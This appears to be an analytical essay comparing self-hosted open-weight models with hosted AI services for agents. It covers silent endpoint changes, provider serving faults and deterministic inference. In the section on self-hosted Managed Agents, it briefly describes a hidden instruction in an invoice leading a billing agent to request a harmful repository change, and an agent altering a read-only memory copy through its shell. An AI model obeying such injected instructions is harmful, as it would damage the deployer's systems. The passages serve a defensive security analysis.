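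The gap between open-weight and closed models used to be wider. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares each open-weight model that beat all earlier ones with the first closed model to get the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, ranked third on the same index, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*.

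For a deployer that pins its model, the model's age soon matters more than whether its weights are open. Suppose a company installs the best open-weight model when it is three months behind the best closed model, and keeps it for a year. If closed models continue to improve at the same pace, the company will end the year fifteen months behind. A company that pins the best closed snapshot for the same year will end it twelve months behind, so choosing open weights accounts for only three of the fifteen months.

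Also, the published gap applies only to deployers that can run the largest open-weight models, which now have nearly 3 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory. A hospital or small manufacturer that runs a smaller model on one server will be further behind.

Defenders of open weights answer that many agent tasks do not need the strongest model. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of Anything, which sells an app-building platform, says in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) that "most agent work isn't hard." Dheeraj Pandey, the chief executive of DevRev, reported that open-weight and frontier models were almost equally accurate on business tasks. DevRev sells customer support software and created the benchmark used in the comparison, so buyers have reason to want the result repeated on other tasks.

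Use of open-weight models has grown. Vercel, a company that routes requests to many models, found that their share of the tokens it handled rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Because this traffic passes through a paid gateway, it is evidence that customers want open-weight models but almost no evidence about self-hosting. Token share also measures volume, and a model can process many tokens while failing at its task.

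The billing company can check whether the index gap matters for its own work by running the same 300 tasks on an open-weight and a closed model. If both pass, the gap is irrelevant to that job, at least until the job changes. If the open-weight model fails six tasks and the closed one fails none, the company would be accepting a failure rate of about 2% in exchange for control over model versions.

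Upgrading a model can leave it with an outdated harness, a drawback that supporters of provider management tend to overlook. Developers write a harness around the limits of a particular model, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) warns that its assumptions about what Claude cannot do alone go out of date as models improve. For example, a harness might break a task into small steps that a newer model no longer needs. The warning applies to deployers that change the model but not the harness. A deployer that changes neither avoids the mismatch but keeps an older model and harness.

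### Control without the weights

The title of *Control the harness, own your sovereignty* (2026), from the open-source cloud software foundation CNCF, fairly sums up the second view. Anthropic's self-hosted Managed Agents, announced as a private beta on 12 November 2026, is the most complete product built on this idea so far. It shows how much a deployer can bring in-house and what remains outside.

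Anthropic used to run the whole service, but since May customers have been able to host the sandboxes. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes this middle option. Each session goes into a queue at Anthropic. A worker program on the customer's machine collects it, carries out each tool call that Claude requests and posts the result back. The worker needs only outgoing web connections, so the customer does not have to open its network to incoming traffic. Anthropic still runs the agent loop and stores the transcripts until the customer deletes them. It also stores the agent's memory and its skills, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work.

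The November version moves the loop and the transcripts as well. The customer installs a server, a PostgreSQL database and the workers.

| Part | Who runs it | What leaves the customer's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Server and harness | Customer | Requests to destinations the customer has configured |
| Database with session history | Customer | The conversation so far, sent with each model request |
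| Workers and sandboxes | Customer | Tool results, sent with model requests, and traffic to permitted hosts |
| Credentials | Customer | The credential itself, sent to the service it unlocks |
| Log of the agent's steps | Customer | Nothing, unless the customer exports it elsewhere |
| Model | Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Everything the model has to read |

In *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz*, a German review of the documentation, Cornelißen (2026) reports that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs. In *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a log of every tool call and its result, which security staff can export to their existing monitoring tools.

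A harness can limit damage by keeping credentials from the agent, whichever model it calls. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the password or key after the agent makes a request. A hidden instruction in an invoice therefore cannot make the billing agent reveal its repository key. It could still make the agent request a harmful change to the repository, and the proxy would add the key to that request too. Pogorelec notes that the protection covers only supported API calls and tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools. Customers would need to check every other service the agent uses.

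Customers cannot switch off model requests, which carry the text of every file the billing agent opens. A list of permitted hosts restricts where the agent can connect, but, as Vonk points out, it does not restrict what reaches the model. A customer can route the requests through its own gateway, which could record or block each one before it leaves.

The compulsory identifiers sent to Anthropic contain no names or content, according to Vonk. They encode when the customer's server created them, and Anthropic can use them to attribute usage to a session or an agent. Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft do not send these identifiers. These customers choose where processing happens by picking a cloud region, because Anthropic's location setting works only with its own API.

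Moving the service in-house also removes some features. Cornelißen lists scheduled deployments, webhooks and ready-made skills for office documents among them, and says customers cannot transfer existing agents or sessions. The company would have to set up its billing agent again on the new server, and its earlier acceptance runs would not cover the new setup, even if the agent ran on the same Claude snapshot.

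The customer also has to secure the server, install updates and spot unusual use, all of which Anthropic used to do. The agent has a real shell with all the permissions of the worker program, so only the surrounding container or virtual machine confines it. Customers with users at different levels of trust need a separate installation for each level. Sessions on the server never expire with age, so a customer that sets no deletion policy will keep every transcript indefinitely.

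Anthropic's *Security model* describes the limits of the company's help for customers who host only the sandbox. Anthropic can detect unusual patterns of use, but it cannot tell whether someone has copied the key to the customer's work queue or whether the customer's sandbox image contains malicious code. A read-only memory store also carries a risk that is easy to overlook. Anthropic rejects any changes the agent tries to save to the store, but the agent can still alter the local copy through its shell, and later steps in the same session may read the altered version.

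Self-hosted Managed Agents gives a deployer much of the logging benefit, except for records that only the model's host can make. The deployer also decides when to update the harness, subject to the reported eight-hour rule. It can replay a failed task with the original prompts and tool results, but it cannot restore the original inference engine, and it can use the original weights only until the snapshot retires. It also cannot air-gap the agent. The second view is therefore most convincing for a deployer whose agent may send text to a provider and whose failures mostly start in the harness and tools, and least convincing for one that must never send text out.

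### Closed models on the customer's premises

Suppliers can answer that last objection by installing a closed model at the customer's site. Google does this with Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, Cohere does it with containers, and OpenAI has placed models at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. A customer with an air-gapped installation can keep every prompt inside its network without using an open-weight model. If the supplier offers its latest model this way, the customer also avoids the capability gap.

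These installations separate where the model runs from who may change it, which self-hosting usually combines. For version pinning, a Cohere customer with its fixed container is in nearly the same position as a deployer with an open-weight model. A customer of Google's connected platform, where Google manages the serving software, is closer to a deployer that calls a snapshot.

An air gap also stops the provider from seeing a customer's traffic. The provider then cannot compare that traffic with other customers', which is the main safety service that providers offer. Google can update a connected installation itself, but someone must carry each release into an air-gapped one that the customer operates. In monitoring and patching, an air-gapped customer with a closed model is much like a self-hoster with an open one, except that the customer's contract sets a deadline for updates.

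The customer still depends on the supplier and cannot publish the weights for outside researchers to repeat a test. Google's customers also lose the software when their subscription ends, so an auditor could replay a 2026 decision in 2030 only if the subscription had lasted until then.

### Factual questions behind the disagreement

Much of the dispute comes down to questions that deployers and researchers could answer by measurement:

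1. How often do providers change a hosted model or its serving system without notice, and how often does such a change make an agent fail more? If harmful changes are rare under a pinned snapshot, self-hosting offers little extra protection.
2. Does an agent repeat its actions when a deployer reruns it on identical weights? If it often does something else, owning the weights is not enough for a reliable replay.
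3. How many failures can engineers explain from the harness log alone? The higher the share, the stronger the second view.
4. How much harm would cutting the network connection prevent, and how much can an agent do with the tools it has inside? Only a model inside the network allows a complete cut.
5. How long do self-hosters leave known flaws in their engines, compared with providers? A gap of a few days would hardly matter to most deployers, but a gap of several months would favour the providers.
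6. How much less often do newer models obey hidden instructions? A large improvement would make a long pin dangerous, on a hosted snapshot as well as on the deployer's own machine.
7. How often does a provider's monitoring catch something that the deployer would have missed in its own logs?
8. How many more mistakes does the best open-weight model that a deployer can afford to run make on that deployer's own tasks? An index of general ability cannot answer this.

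## How often hosted models change without notice

GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51%, close to chance, in June. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same period, and both models made more formatting mistakes when they wrote code. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the March and June models were openly different versions, so a customer who called the March snapshot would not have seen the drop. Even so, people often cite these results as evidence that hosted models change without warning.

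The drop is therefore evidence about aliases, not snapshots. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) catalogues common faults in software that uses language models. It counts calling an alias as a fault and recommends an "immutable" snapshot instead. To find out whether snapshots really are immutable, researchers have to test the same endpoints repeatedly, which used to be expensive. One project ran a general benchmark on five hosted models four times a day, for $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days.

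### Detecting a change from one token

Chauvin and colleagues made such testing cheap with a method called log probability tracking. It compares an endpoint's outputs in two periods:

1. The researchers send the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Endpoints that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. They repeat the request several times, because the numbers fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed anything.
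3. They average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one response, they give it the lowest value in that response.
4. For each token, they take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, *S*.
5. They run a permutation test, which means that they pool the responses from both periods, split them at random into two groups and recalculate *S*, many times over. The share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one is the *p*-value. If it is very small, the endpoint has probably changed.

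Suppose there are only two tokens. One averages −0.5 in the first week and −0.9 in the second, and the other averages −1.2 and then −1.0. Then *S* is (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. If only 2 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.3, the *p*-value is 0.002.

A single letter is enough because most changes to a model alter all its weights a little, which shifts its output on almost any prompt. In laboratory tests on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint every hour would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly running 100 algebra questions.

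### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They tracked some endpoints for only part of that time, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years (one endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year).

For this live monitoring, they replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the next set, and counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The stricter rule limits false alarms but misses many small changes that the permutation test would detect.

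The paper reports 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of the 37 occurred on free endpoints whose paid versions also changed, so the number of separate events is probably slightly lower.

| Provider | Endpoint-years | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 1.6 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
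| Crusoe | 1.1 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 2.8 | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 1.8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 42.8 | 189 | 37 | 0.86 |

If changes arrive at random at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−*r*). That chance is about 42% at the average endpoint's rate of 0.86 a year, and 11% at Fireworks' rate. A deployer whose billing agent had passed its 300 acceptance runs on an average endpoint would face a 19% chance of a change within three months.

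Individual endpoints differed widely from the average. At least 160 of the 189 had no detected change, while one at Nebius and one at Fireworks had three each. With this much variation, more than 42% of endpoints would go a year without a change, and some deployers would see several.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The other three were on closed models, one at xAI and two at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. One of the Azure changes affected OpenAI's GPT-4o, although OpenAI's own endpoints showed no changes.

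OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes over 6.9 endpoint-years, including some on dated snapshots such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The shortcut for failure-free runs also works for time, so the 95% upper bound is 3 / 6.9, or about 0.43 changes a year. The data fit an endpoint that never changes, but also one that changes every two years or so and has a 65% chance of going a year without a change. This bound is a little optimistic because it treats the 19 endpoints as independent, when one engine upgrade could affect many of them together.

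Nobody outside the providers can check the 37 suspected changes against a record of actual changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some early cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. Nebius said it makes changes regularly, which is consistent with the finding.

The sample also omits much of the market. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The ten providers they monitored did not include Anthropic or Google.

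Finally, a detected change may not affect an agent's work. The method cannot distinguish new weights from a new graphics processor. In one case at Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens. The method could also miss a change, such as a provider shortening answers at busy hours, if the first token stayed the same.

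### Redirects and unstable hosts

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect model changes from the output text alone. At temperature zero, a model usually gives the same first token every time it receives the same prompt. For some prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny numerical variations decide which one appears. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, and the same token then appears every time.

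The researchers find border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping the ones that produce more than one answer. They collect 50 responses to each of five border inputs as a reference, then send each prompt three times a day and measure how much the new answers differ from the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. They count a change when the average difference stays below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four days.

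In 23 days, 8 of the 53 monitored endpoints changed. That is 8 changes in 3.3 endpoint-years, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 data. With only eight events, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to nearly 5. The endpoints were also cheap, averaging $0.38 per million input tokens, so the rate may not apply to more expensive services.

One of the eight changes was not silent, because Together AI, a third-party host, had announced it in its changelog. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with about twice as many parameters. An agent that kept calling the old name would have received answers from the new model, and its deployer would have known only by reading the changelog.

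Six days earlier, Together AI had redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1. The monitoring also detected changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at two other hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Chauvin and colleagues think these hosts may have made a similar swap but have no confirmation.

Hosts can also differ in how consistently they serve the same model. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor that sends a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint, usually every few hours, and compares the spread of the answers with an earlier baseline. When they tested it on a model they ran themselves, the monitor detected a new inference engine or a lower numerical precision at the next check.

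In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues repeatedly checked several hosts of Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, an open-weight model from Moonshot, for changes. They never detected a change at Moonshot's own endpoint, but they detected one at DeepInfra's in nearly every check. DeepInfra may have spread requests over machines with different settings, so that each check reached a different mix; it is unlikely to have rebuilt its system every few hours. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such mixing can make a constantly unstable endpoint look like one that keeps changing. Constant instability is no better for a deployer than repeated changes, because an acceptance test would cover only the machines that happened to handle it.

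They could confirm the cause in one case. In December their monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which told them it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The weights presumably did not change.

### Pinned names over weeks and months

The 2025 monitoring found no changes at OpenAI, but a longer experiment suggests that a dated snapshot can drift. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 decide how much to invest in a fictional start-up, varying only the founder's name, gender and university. Facchini made 5,400 calls on 14 September 2025 and another 5,400 with identical prompts exactly a year later.

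Facchini compared nine effects, such as how much more money the model gave to founders from elite universities. Together, the effects differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.005). The advantage of an elite university shrank by about a fifth, and the advantage of a French name over a white American one disappeared. Neither change was statistically significant on its own in the stricter of Facchini's two analyses. A repeat five weeks later showed no detectable further change, which makes it less likely that the difference between the two years was ordinary variation between runs.

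The practical effect was small. The model chose to invest every time in both years, and the average amount it invested fell by 4.7%. A similar drift might never change the decisions of a billing agent that only approves or rejects invoices, but it could matter for one that estimates refund amounts.

The evidence is also incomplete. Facchini's program requested the snapshot by name in 2025 but did not record which model OpenAI reported using, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The outputs alone cannot show whether OpenAI changed the serving system or the model.

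A change to the serving system is plausible because, according to OpenAI's documentation, its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and can alter the output of an unchanged model. If so, OpenAI probably made changes during the 6.9 endpoint-years with no detected changes, but they were too small to raise *S* above 1.0. This is reassuring for a deployer worried about sudden failures, but less so for one that needs exactly the same behaviour for years.

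Of the five other pinned models whose names stayed the same between September and October 2026, GPT-4.1, a DeepSeek model and a Mistral model showed no reliable change. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew by about a quarter over those five weeks, with no announced change to explain it. Facchini noticed that part of the October run was much slower than the rest, which suggests that Anthropic's system was serving requests under two different conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference fell by half, but it had varied just as much within a single run in September, so Facchini attributes the fall to general instability.

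Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, also saw a model's behavior drift while its name stayed the same. Over seven weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's measured preference for whichever option came first moved by 0.091. When Huang repeated identical questions to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 two to four weeks apart, their average answers moved by no more than 0.007. The two measures differ, and the Sonnet 4.6 figure rests on only 11 groups of questions, so this evidence is suggestive rather than strong.

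Huang also found that GPT-5.6 Luna gave a different answer to about 14% of repeated questions within two weeks, yet its average position did not move. A deployer running its own checks would have raised hundreds of false alarms if it had treated every changed answer as a sign that the model had changed.

Some model names that look fixed can later point to a different model. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026, and from 8 October it sent requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash. If a deployer had finished its acceptance tests on release day, the results would have applied to the model it was using for eight weeks. Google recorded the redirect in its changelog, but Facchini found that providers disclose such changes on their websites and not in the model's responses. Google promises no minimum notice for stable models, while Together AI promises three days' notice of a redirect.

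### Faults in Anthropic's serving system

A provider can also change a model's behaviour by accident. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how each fault arose, none of which involved a change to the model's weights.

From 5 August, Anthropic's router mistakenly sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

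On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on some of its servers. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a fault that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates the code for Google's TPU chips. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and may have affected two other models. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it behaved differently when engineers switched on debugging tools.

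Requesting a specific model snapshot would not have prevented these faults, because they were in the systems that served the snapshots. Choosing a different seller would have helped more. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect either service.

Even the initial 0.8% could matter for an agent. The routing was "sticky", meaning that later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so an affected task would have had many degraded steps. Random misrouting would have affected more tasks, with fewer degraded steps in each. A third of fifty-call tasks would have included at least one request that went to the wrong server.

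A customer's own tests would probably have missed the early phase. With 50 checks a day, the chance of at least one reaching a wrong server was about a third, and that check might still have passed. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy controls also limited its engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine, whereas a self-hoster can read all of its agent's work.

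A company running an open-weight model on its own servers would have avoided these three faults, but it could have had similar ones. Its engine and compiler contain bugs too, and a small team might never track down one that disappears during debugging. Self-hosting does let the company choose when its software changes. The compiler bug caused trouble because Anthropic changed its code while customers were using the model. If a self-hosting company changes nothing after its acceptance tests, any such bug will at least have been present during those tests.

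### Faults in Anthropic's harness

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse at coding. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these new complaints to three changes to the harness of its coding product, and reports that the API (the interface through which other software calls the models) was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the program sometimes seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. It notified users within the product, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April after complaints.

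On 26 March Anthropic introduced a feature meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd tool choices. Code reviews and automated tests did not catch the bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April.

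On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no problem. The instruction later lowered scores by 3% on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

A billing agent running in Claude Code would have had all three problems even with the model pinned, but not if it had called the same Claude snapshot through its deployer's own harness. Anthropic delivered its fixes in numbered releases of Claude Code, so a deployer could probably also have avoided the problems by holding back updates to the program.

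Self-hosting the model is neither necessary nor sufficient here. A company can run an open-weight model on its own hardware and still use a coding harness that updates itself. The episode supports the view that deployers should control the harness first.

xAI had a related problem with Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Three times in 2025, someone put an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, into use there. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a faulty update for the third. A customer that supplied its own system prompt through xAI's API would not have received the altered one.

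| Change | Layer | Would a model snapshot have prevented it? | Would the deployer's own fixed harness have prevented it? | Would self-hosting the model have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | Router | No | No | Yes |
| Stray characters and syntax errors | Engine configuration | No | No | Yes |
| Most probable token dropped | Engine and compiler | No | No | Yes, unless the deployer's own engine had a similar bug |
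| Lower default reasoning effort | Harness | No | Yes | Only with a fixed harness |
| Reasoning deleted at every turn | Harness | No | Yes | Only with a fixed harness |
| Word limits in the instructions | Harness | No | Yes | Only with a fixed harness |
| Together AI's redirect to another model | Weights | No, the old name already included a version number | No | Yes |

### The comparison that most favours self-hosting

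The advantage of self-hosting is clearest in comparison with third-party hosts of open-weight models. In the 2025 monitoring, the six hosts other than Azure had 34 suspected changes in 31.4 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year. OpenAI and xAI, which were selling their own models, had one suspected change between them in 9.7 endpoint-years, or about 0.1 per endpoint per year. A deployer that moves from a third-party host to its own hardware can also keep the same model, so it loses no capability.

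Paying the developer for hosted access to the open-weight model might bring much of the same stability without your own hardware, but the evidence is thin. Moonshot's endpoint was perfectly stable in November 2025, though that is only one model in one month. Chauvin and colleagues monitored DeepSeek's own endpoint for only about five weeks.

Using a snapshot already prevents the large changes that an alias allows. Self-hosting also avoids faults in the provider's serving system and whatever slow drift Facchini and Huang detected. Serving faults can be serious, as Anthropic's were, but the monitoring doesn't show how often they occur at Anthropic or Google.

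Nobody in these monitoring projects ran an agent before and after a detected change. The rates therefore measure how often a deployer's acceptance tests stop applying, not how often its agent starts to fail more often. Some of the 37 suspected changes may have improved the model, and others may have made no difference to any task.

A deployer that stays with a host can also run the monitoring itself. Border-input tracking with hourly checks cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year, and a deployer could rerun its 300 acceptance tests whenever the monitor raised an alarm. However, Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched, and the method needs a temperature at or near zero, which newer Claude models do not accept. It also detects a change only after the change has happened.

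## Whether fixed weights give repeatable agent behaviour

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, and changes nothing after its acceptance tests, avoids the unannounced changes that affect hosted models. It may still get different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. One different word early in an agent's task can lead to different edits at the end. Engineers can remove most of this variation, but they have to do more than fix the weights.

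### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A chip rounds after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose the chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004 at each step and rounds it to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 and 8, and their sum, 1,008, rounds to 1,010.

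Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

The number of requests in a batch affects the order of addition, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun*. A chip handling a single request may split each sum between several processing units to keep them all busy, but with many requests it has enough work to give each unit whole sums. In the example above, the same request would get 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one.

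In one test, a graphics processor (GPU) repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gave identical results every time. This is evidence against the common explanation that outputs vary because the chip's units finish in an unpredictable order. An engine that receives exactly the same set of requests will also produce the same results, but the sender of one request does not control the others, which come from strangers at a provider and from a company's other agents on its own server.

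These rounding differences are tiny, so they change the text only where two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. He gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, which all shared their first 102 tokens, ending just before Feynman's birthplace. At token 103, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The most common text appeared only 78 times, so most of the divergence came after that point.

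Both birthplaces are correct, but load can also change the substance of an answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave SGLang the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark under different loads and changed nothing else. The answer changed on 33 of them, or 2.5%. If a company runs its 300 acceptance tests on ten copies of the billing agent at once and then deploys a single copy, the agent will work under a different load from the one it was tested under. The overall failure rate may well be the same, but an invoice that passed the test could still fail in use.

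### Deterministic modes and what they cost

When He replaced the relevant routines in vLLM with batch-invariant ones, which always add the numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the change raised the time to generate 1,000 short texts from 26 to 42 seconds.

Both major open engines now have a built-in deterministic mode. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* shows how to turn it on with one setting. The mode also works above temperature zero if the deployer fixes the seed, a number from which the engine derives its random choices. A deployer can therefore get varied outputs and still reproduce any of them.

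SGLang's deterministic mode can slow agents down. An agent sends its whole conversation again at every step, and engines save time by caching the part they have already processed. This cache does not work in deterministic mode with FlashInfer, one of the components SGLang can use to process the conversation. Deployers with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips may want to check which component they are using, because SGLang may select FlashInfer by default on those chips.

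According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the batch-invariant mode is still in beta. It at first supported only NVIDIA's H- and B-series chips, but now also supports NVIDIA's previous generation, AMD's Instinct accelerators and some Intel hardware. vLLM also has a version for Huawei's Atlas and Ascend products. On several GPUs, the mode does not yet cover models with certain unusual layer sizes.

The developers' list of tested models includes DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b but no Kimi model, so anyone deploying the strongest open weights would have to test the mode themselves. An earlier version of the list included Qwen3-Next-80B, but the current one doesn't, so deployers should repeat the test whenever they upgrade the engine.

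The first measurements of how much deterministic inference slows a model down came from a small model on one GPU. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, published in 2025 by LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reported an average slowdown of 34%. Later tests on larger models found much greater slowdowns.

| Test | Model | Effect of deterministic operation |
|---|---|---|
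| Thinking Machines Lab, modified vLLM | Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 62% more time |
| LMSYS, SGLang's first mode | Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 34% more time on average |
| Zhao and colleagues, vLLM's mode | Three large models, including DeepSeek-V3 | Up to 74% less output per second |
| Xin and colleagues, SGLang's mode | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B on four GPUs | 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token |
| Xin and colleagues, vLLM's mode | Same | 2.8 to 10.3 times as long per token |
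| Xin and colleagues, their own system | Same | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token |

If a billing task takes five minutes, nearly all of it in the model, SGLang's deterministic mode would stretch it to somewhere between 8 and 32 minutes. A company could easily accept that delay for one investigation, and LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging. But if the company switches it on only after a failure in the ordinary mode, the rerun may take another branch and handle the invoice correctly. To be sure of replaying failures, the company has to run all its live work in the slower mode.

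An organisation that hosts its own model may not be able to limit the slowdown from deterministic processing to its most important tasks. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding a single request that needed determinism to a batch forced the whole batch through slower, deterministic routines, and output per second fell by 56%. The system proposed in the paper avoids this by generating all text at full speed, then running a deterministic check only on the requests that need it and redoing any part that fails.

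Two other research systems are designed to make every request deterministic with less slowdown. Zhao and colleagues' system processes each new prompt alone, then pads every batch to one fixed size so that the chip always adds numbers in the same order. It produced 15% to 324% more output per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. They built it for busy servers, and it can be slower than vLLM's mode when only one request is active. Their test of determinism covered only 32 prompts per model, with up to eight tokens of output each, far fewer than an agent would generate during a task.

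Xin and colleagues keep the engine's fast routines, but before deployment they fix the settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. This slows the engine by 4% to 17%, which would be little enough for most deployers to keep determinism on permanently. The slowdown stays that small only if the settings are tuned to the expected traffic. With settings tuned for a different kind of traffic, the engine can take about four times as long. A company that retunes after its traffic changes also has to keep the old settings, because old runs will replay exactly only under those.

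Batch invariance does not keep outputs the same when the number of GPUs changes. Large models need several GPUs, and the engine adds up partial results from each, so changing the number changes the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports tests of Qwen3-8B in 12 configurations, which combined four GPU counts with three batch sizes. On competition mathematics questions, the 12 configurations gave 12 different outputs. Batch-invariant routines reduced this to about eight on average, and also fixing the order of addition across GPUs reduced it to one. The full method took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary operation. A company would need something like it if it ran live agents on eight GPUs and investigated their failures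 on a test machine with two.

A deployer with its own hardware can also process one request at a time, which a provider's customer cannot arrange. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model run this way with a fixed seed replays exactly. *LEAP* (2026) likewise found that an agent made identical decisions throughout every task each time it was run normally. *LEAP* also tested speeding agents up by guessing their next actions and checking several guesses in one batch. On planning tasks, only 83% to 96% of these faster runs matched the normal ones.

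Processing one request at a time leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused, and it may not make the agent's behaviour repeatable when engineers restart a task from the middle. In the original run, the engine generated the agent's earlier replies one token at a time. In the restarted run, it may read them all at once as part of the prompt, and Xin and colleagues point out that this groups the additions differently.

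### From one token to a whole task

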